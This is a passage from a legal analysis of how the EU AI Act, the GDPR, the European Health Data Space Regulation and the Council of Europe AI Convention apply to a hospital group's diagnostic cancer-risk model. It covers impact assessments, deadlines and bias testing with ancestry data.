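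Most diagnostic AI is high-risk because it is a medical device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. If the software has no Annex III use as well, the hospital does not have to do a FRIA. (A hospital that builds a device solely for its own use may not need a notified body either, in which case the AI is probably not high-risk at all.)

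This seems odd, since a tool that overlooks tumours can do more harm than many of the systems in Annex III. The best justification is that device law already requires tests of safety and performance. But it does much less to establish whether patients can challenge a result or whether a hospital should be scoring them at all, so the DPIA has to cover those questions for these systems.

Three uses in point 5 of Annex III matter most in healthcare: deciding, on behalf of a public authority, who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare; assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance; and triaging emergency patients or prioritising emergency calls. Every deployer must do a FRIA for the insurance use. For the other two, only public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, which can include private hospitals, must do one.

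| System | Why it is high-risk | FRIA? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group's cancer-risk model | Medical device | No, unless it decides who is eligible for a public service |
| Radiology tool that moves urgent scans up the queue | Medical device, possibly emergency triage | Debatable in an emergency department |
| Software that ranks patients arriving at a public emergency department | Emergency triage, and often a medical device | Yes |
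| Public authority's tool for deciding who gets funded home nursing | Eligibility for public healthcare | Yes |
| Private insurer's model for setting health premiums | Insurance pricing | Yes |
| Lone doctor's transcription tool | Usually not high-risk | No |

Under the draft guidelines, emergency triage systems only "may qualify" as high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A hospital should also check the other modules in the software it buys, because Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that the draft guidelines treat a whole AI system as high-risk if one module has an Annex III use.

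Whether the hospital group's model decides eligibility for public healthcare is debatable. If the hospitals are public, the scores help determine who is offered closer screening, which is a healthcare service. But doctors decide every day who needs which test, and it would be strange to treat every such judgement as a ruling on eligibility. Annex III mentions eligibility together with granting, reducing and revoking benefits, which suggests that the term refers to administrative decisions.

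I find the second view more convincing as long as the model only adds patients to the screening list. It would be much weaker if the clinics could see only 500 of the 1,438 flagged patients and the model picked the 500 with the highest scores. The model would then be rationing a public service, so the group should do a FRIA.

### When the duties apply

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules, including the FRIA, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk as a medical device. The amended text does not specify which date applies to a triage tool that falls into both categories, so a hospital should plan for the earlier one.

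Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Suppose the group scores its first patient in January 2028. The model would already be in use when the rules for medical devices start to apply that August, so it would be exempt at first. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which excludes changes the provider planned and assessed in advance. Yearly retraining on the same data fields might therefore not end the exemption, but adding pharmacy records probably would. If the model also decided eligibility for a public service, the group would need a FRIA before scoring that first patient, because January 2028 is after the Annex III date.

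None of these dates delays the DPIA.

### What the provider must tell the hospital

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that cover its accuracy, known risks, input data and human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people. Under Article 26(9), a deployer that has to do a DPIA must use this information in it. Both articles apply to medical devices, so the group would benefit from them even without doing a FRIA.

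The hospital still has to add its own figures. The instructions might give the model's sensitivity, but only the hospital can work out how many of its patients the model would miss.

It is safer to put the supplier's duty to provide information in the contract as well, because the AI Act will not require the information for medical devices until August 2028 and may require less of it after that. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Article 13, where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so hospitals would still have to use whatever information they received.

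### Ancestry data for bias tests

The Omnibus also helps the group address a gap in its risk assessment. The group needs to know patients' ancestry to check whether the model misses more carriers of minority ancestry, but data revealing ethnic origin are a special category under the GDPR. The new Article 4a of the AI Act, which already applies, allows providers and deployers to process special categories exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

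The organisation may use these data only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate for the test. It must pseudonymise the data, control access, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

Under the conditions, no other party may access the data, so the group would have to run the test itself and send its supplier only totals, such as "15 of 25 carriers found". The deletion rule also makes it harder to repeat the test after each retraining. The group could argue that it has not corrected a bias until several versions of the model have passed the test, but it should put that argument and a firm end date in the DPIA.

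### Getting records through the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation (EU 2025/327) creates a common procedure for using health data held by other organisations. The permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms as part of health research that aims to benefit people such as patients or health professionals. The group can train on its own hospitals' records without this procedure. It would need a permit to obtain other hospitals' records through the procedure, for example to test the model on more carriers of minority ancestry.

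1. The developer applies to a health data access body, a public body that each member state must designate. It describes the data, the purpose, the expected benefit and the safeguards. If it wants pseudonymised records, it must explain why anonymous data would not be enough and how the processing would comply with the GDPR.
2. The access body decides within three months of receiving a complete application, or six if it needs an extension.
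3. The hospitals that hold the data deliver them to the access body within three months, or six in justified cases.
4. The access body prepares the data and normally makes them available within another two months.
5. The developer works in a secure processing environment, which only the people named in the permit can enter. The permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, for up to ten more.

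The process could therefore take eight months from a complete application, or 14 with both extensions.

The developer's biggest obstacle is taking the trained model out. The access body must check every download and may release only non-personal data. A model that leaks as much as the one in the group's membership-test example would probably have to stay inside. Training with differential privacy could make the model easier to release, but it would then find fewer carriers. A rule meant to protect patients in the training data could therefore lead to more missed diagnoses among patients the model later scores.

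Testing an existing model is easier. The group could bring its model into the secure environment, run it on other hospitals' records and take out only a table of results.

Developers must not re-identify patients or try to. Anyone who does, or who extracts personal data from the environment, risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or, for a company, 4 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. It is less clear whether a developer may attack its own model to see whether it leaks. A membership test on coded records need not reveal anyone's name, so a lawful test should be possible. The developer should still describe the test in its application and ask for the permit to cover it.

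The controller changes during the process. The hospital is the controller when it hands over its records, and the access body is the controller when it combines and prepares them. Once the developer starts work in the secure environment, it becomes the controller and the access body acts as its processor.

The developer therefore still needs a DPIA if it processes personal health data on a large scale. The permit procedure checks whether the data are necessary and whether there is a legal basis under Article 6(1) GDPR, but the access body does not have to estimate how many carriers the finished model will miss. The exemption in Article 35(10) GDPR is unlikely to help, because the regulation does not cover any specific model. A hospital that only hands over records has a better claim to the exemption, since the regulation obliges it to hand them over. It would still need to show that the EU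 legislature had assessed the data protection impact.

These rules apply from 26 March 2029 to most kinds of health data, including patient records, and from 26 March 2031 to genetic and genomic data. Member states may add stricter safeguards for genomes. Other developers with a permit will be able to use the group's own records from 2029 and its 12,000 genomes from 2031. The group should add this reuse to its DPIA, because patients who agreed to a local cancer project may not expect a company in another country to study their DNA.

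Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but opting out does not affect permits the access body has already issued. The opt-out covers only secondary use under the regulation, but a patient may wrongly believe it also stops the group from training its own model on their records. The group's privacy notice should explain the difference.

If a developer unexpectedly discovers something significant about a patient's health, the regulation also requires it to tell the access body, which informs the hospital. The hospital then tells the patient or their doctor, as national law provides, unless the patient has asked not to know.

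### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty is separate from Convention 108+ and protects democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention is not yet in force. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only the EU's ratification, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more states, including three members, ratified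 it in December 2026, it would not apply before 1 April 2027.

Article 16 requires parties to the treaty to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI systems. These measures must take into account how severe and likely the effects are, continue throughout the system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also include testing before first use and the views of the people affected. The duty falls on the parties, which decide what to require of hospitals and companies.

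The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private organisations through the AI Act, and that other EU law may contribute. The FRIA alone could not meet the convention's requirements for health AI, since it leaves out most medical devices. For the hospital group, the risk management that the AI Act requires of providers would meet some of those requirements, and the DPIA would meet much of the rest.

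HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's voluntary method for this kind of assessment, adopted by its Committee on Artificial Intelligence in November 2024. It has four parts:

- a context-based risk analysis, which looks at the setting, design and planned use to decide how thorough the assessment needs to be
- engagement with the people the system may affect
- a risk and impact assessment
- a plan to reduce the harm and give people a remedy

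The assessors then repeat the work as the system or its setting changes. Under HUDERIA, they consider how serious a harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed, and how likely it is. Looking at these separately helps the hospital group because false alarms affect far more people than missed carriers do, but a genetic test usually corrects a false alarm, whereas a cancer found late may be incurable.

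The group does not have to use HUDERIA. If it has already done its DPIA properly, starting again with a new method would add little. It could still borrow the question about reversibility.

### One document or two

The combined template from DPD en xarxa starts with a single description of the project, the data and the AI system, which is used for both assessments. It then has about 40 pages for the DPIA and five for the FRIA. Writing the description once makes mistakes less likely. The hospital group already has two estimates of how many carriers the model will miss, and two teams writing separate documents could easily use different ones.

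However, the template still rates risks in two ways. The DPIA part has 18 pages on data security risks, which it rates by impact and probability, but only about two on risks to people. The FRIA part has its own matrices, which also consider exposure and the effort needed to overcome the harm. A missed carrier is not a data security risk, so the group's most serious risk might get its only detailed analysis in the FRIA part, the shortest in the document. An organisation that did not need a FRIA might skip that part.

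There are also practical reasons to keep two documents. The DPIA has to be ready before training starts, perhaps years before the FRIA is due. The two may go to different regulators, and the market surveillance authority has no obvious need for a detailed account of the hospital's security weaknesses. Different organisations may also be responsible for them, since a supplier that is a joint controller for training may not be a deployer.

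It is probably best to write one shared description and one risk table, followed by two short conclusions, one for each legal test. A hospital that needs only a DPIA could add a page on oversight and complaints. This would take an hour or two and give the hospital group a head start if a regulator decided that its model does determine eligibility for public healthcare.

### What the hospital group needs

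The table assumes the supplier is the model's manufacturer under device law and its provider under the AI Act. The group could take on those duties if it put the model into service under its own name.

| Assessment | Who does it | When | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | The group, with the supplier if it is a joint controller for training | Before extracting the first record; updated before scoring the first patient | Yes |
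| Prior consultation | The group | After the DPIA and before extraction | Yes, on the current risk ratings |
| Impact examination under Convention 108+ | The group and, where applicable, the supplier | Before processing, as national law requires | Yes, but a proper DPIA should cover the group's part |
| Medical device conformity assessment | The supplier, with a notified body | Before the model guides ordinary care | Almost certainly |
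| AI Act conformity assessment | The supplier, as part of the device assessment | From 2 August 2028; later if the model is already in use | Yes, once the rules apply to the model |
| FRIA | The group, as deployer | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Only if the model decides eligibility for a public service |
| Health data permit, with its own DPIA | Whoever wants other hospitals' records through the European Health Data Space | From 26 March 2029, or 26 March 2031 for genomes | Only if the project uses this route |
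| DPIA update for sharing the group's own data | The group, as data holder | Before the same two dates | Advisable |
| HUDERIA | The group, if it wishes | At any time | No |
| Swiss DPIA | The Basel hospital, if it joins | Before it processes any patient data for the project | Yes |
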